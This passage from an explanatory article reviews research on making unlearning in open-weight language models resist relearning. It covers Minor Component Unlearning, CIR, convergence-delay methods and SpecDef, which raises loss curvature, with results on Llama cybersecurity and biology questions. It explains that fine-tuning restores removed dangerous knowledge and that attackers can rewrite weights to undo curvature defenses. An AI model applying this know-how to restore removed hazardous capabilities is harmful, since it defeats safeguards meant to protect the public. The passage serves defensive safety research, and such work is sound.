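where c is a constant. Suppose cσ² is 1 for a dominant component and 0.01 for a minor one. After five steps, relearning has reversed 99 percent of the change along the dominant component and 5 percent along the minor one. After 500 steps, it has reversed 99 percent along the minor component too. By this formula, moving the change into minor components only delays recovery. Xiao and colleagues argue further that relearning gradients along minor components tend to cancel across examples, so that an attacker can't reliably reconstruct these components even with unlimited steps. But that argument also relies on the linearized model, and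 it can't overturn the fact that a weight change of −D restores everything.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with an existing unlearning loss called MLP Breaking and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. The table shows the percentage of held-out cybersecurity questions that a Llama model with eight billion weights answered correctly. The model scored 57.6 percent before unlearning.

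| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by 5.6 points. The rise in accuracy during relearning shrank from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but this overstates the improvement because the model with CIR alone started below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Most of the resistance to relearning came from CIR, and MCU achieved little without it.

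The choice of directions to remove affected accuracy after relearning. Accuracy was 31.6 percent after removing the 32 dominant directions, compared with 36.9 percent for 32 from the middle of the ranking and 37.6 percent for 32 random ones. However, the comparison doesn't include a model that never trained on the removed facts, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining recovery reflects knowledge left in the weights.

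### What slowing convergence can promise

Some methods are designed to delay relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones so that they resemble an untrained network's weights.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, examine what such delays can guarantee. They start from standard results about gradient descent. If L is the greatest curvature of a convex loss, the best general method that uses only gradients reaches a loss within ε of the minimum in about

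√(2L‖θ_start − θ*‖² / ε)

steps, where θ* is the solution. Doubling the distance to the solution doubles this number, and making the curvature 10,000 times greater multiplies it by 100. The formula describes the worst case for a whole class of losses, so a high value doesn't prove that every dataset will take that long to learn.

Rosati and colleagues consider distance a poor way to slow training, because a pretrained model's weights are usually already close to a solution for the new task. They increase the curvature of the loss instead. High curvature forces the trainer to use a low learning rate, because larger steps overshoot and increase the loss.

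In the two-weight network, curvature can rise without any change in behavior. At a = 2, b = 3, the greatest curvature is 13, and plain gradient descent is stable at learning rates up to about 0.15. At a = 1000, b = 0.006, the function is the same but the curvature is about a million, so the learning rate must stay below 0.000002. SpecDef, a method developed by Rosati and colleagues, makes a similar change to some of a language model's weight matrices and compensates for it elsewhere. They prove that this can raise the curvature as far as the developer wants without changing the outputs.

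Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with nine earlier unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning each model on dangerous biology and counting the steps until it answered 60 percent of the test questions correctly. At the highest learning rate, the earlier versions needed 20 to 66 steps on average, compared with 10 for the original model. With a strong enough SpecDef setting, training broke down at every learning rate tested. The researchers count this as success because the resulting model is no longer useful.

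The experiments also included a different model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. It needed 126 steps at the highest learning rate. The two kinds of model aren't directly comparable, but the result fits the earlier point that even a model never trained on the material can learn it.

The guarantee applies only to someone who trains the weights as the developer released them. A developer can rewrite a network so that it trains slowly, but an informed attacker can use the same freedom to rewrite it so that it trains quickly. Rosati and colleagues prove that this defeats a broad class of defenses, including their own, and that the attacker's model has to grow only linearly. Under their assumptions about the network and its data, any method that preserves the outputs and raises curvature without limit must work through the weight matrices, so it belongs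 to this class. Their analysis excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch.

They therefore distinguish security against determined attackers, which controlling the convergence rate can't provide, from safety against accidental misuse. A delay may be enough to prevent accidental misuse, because an ordinary user whose fine-tuning would have restored removed knowledge by accident has no reason to work around it.
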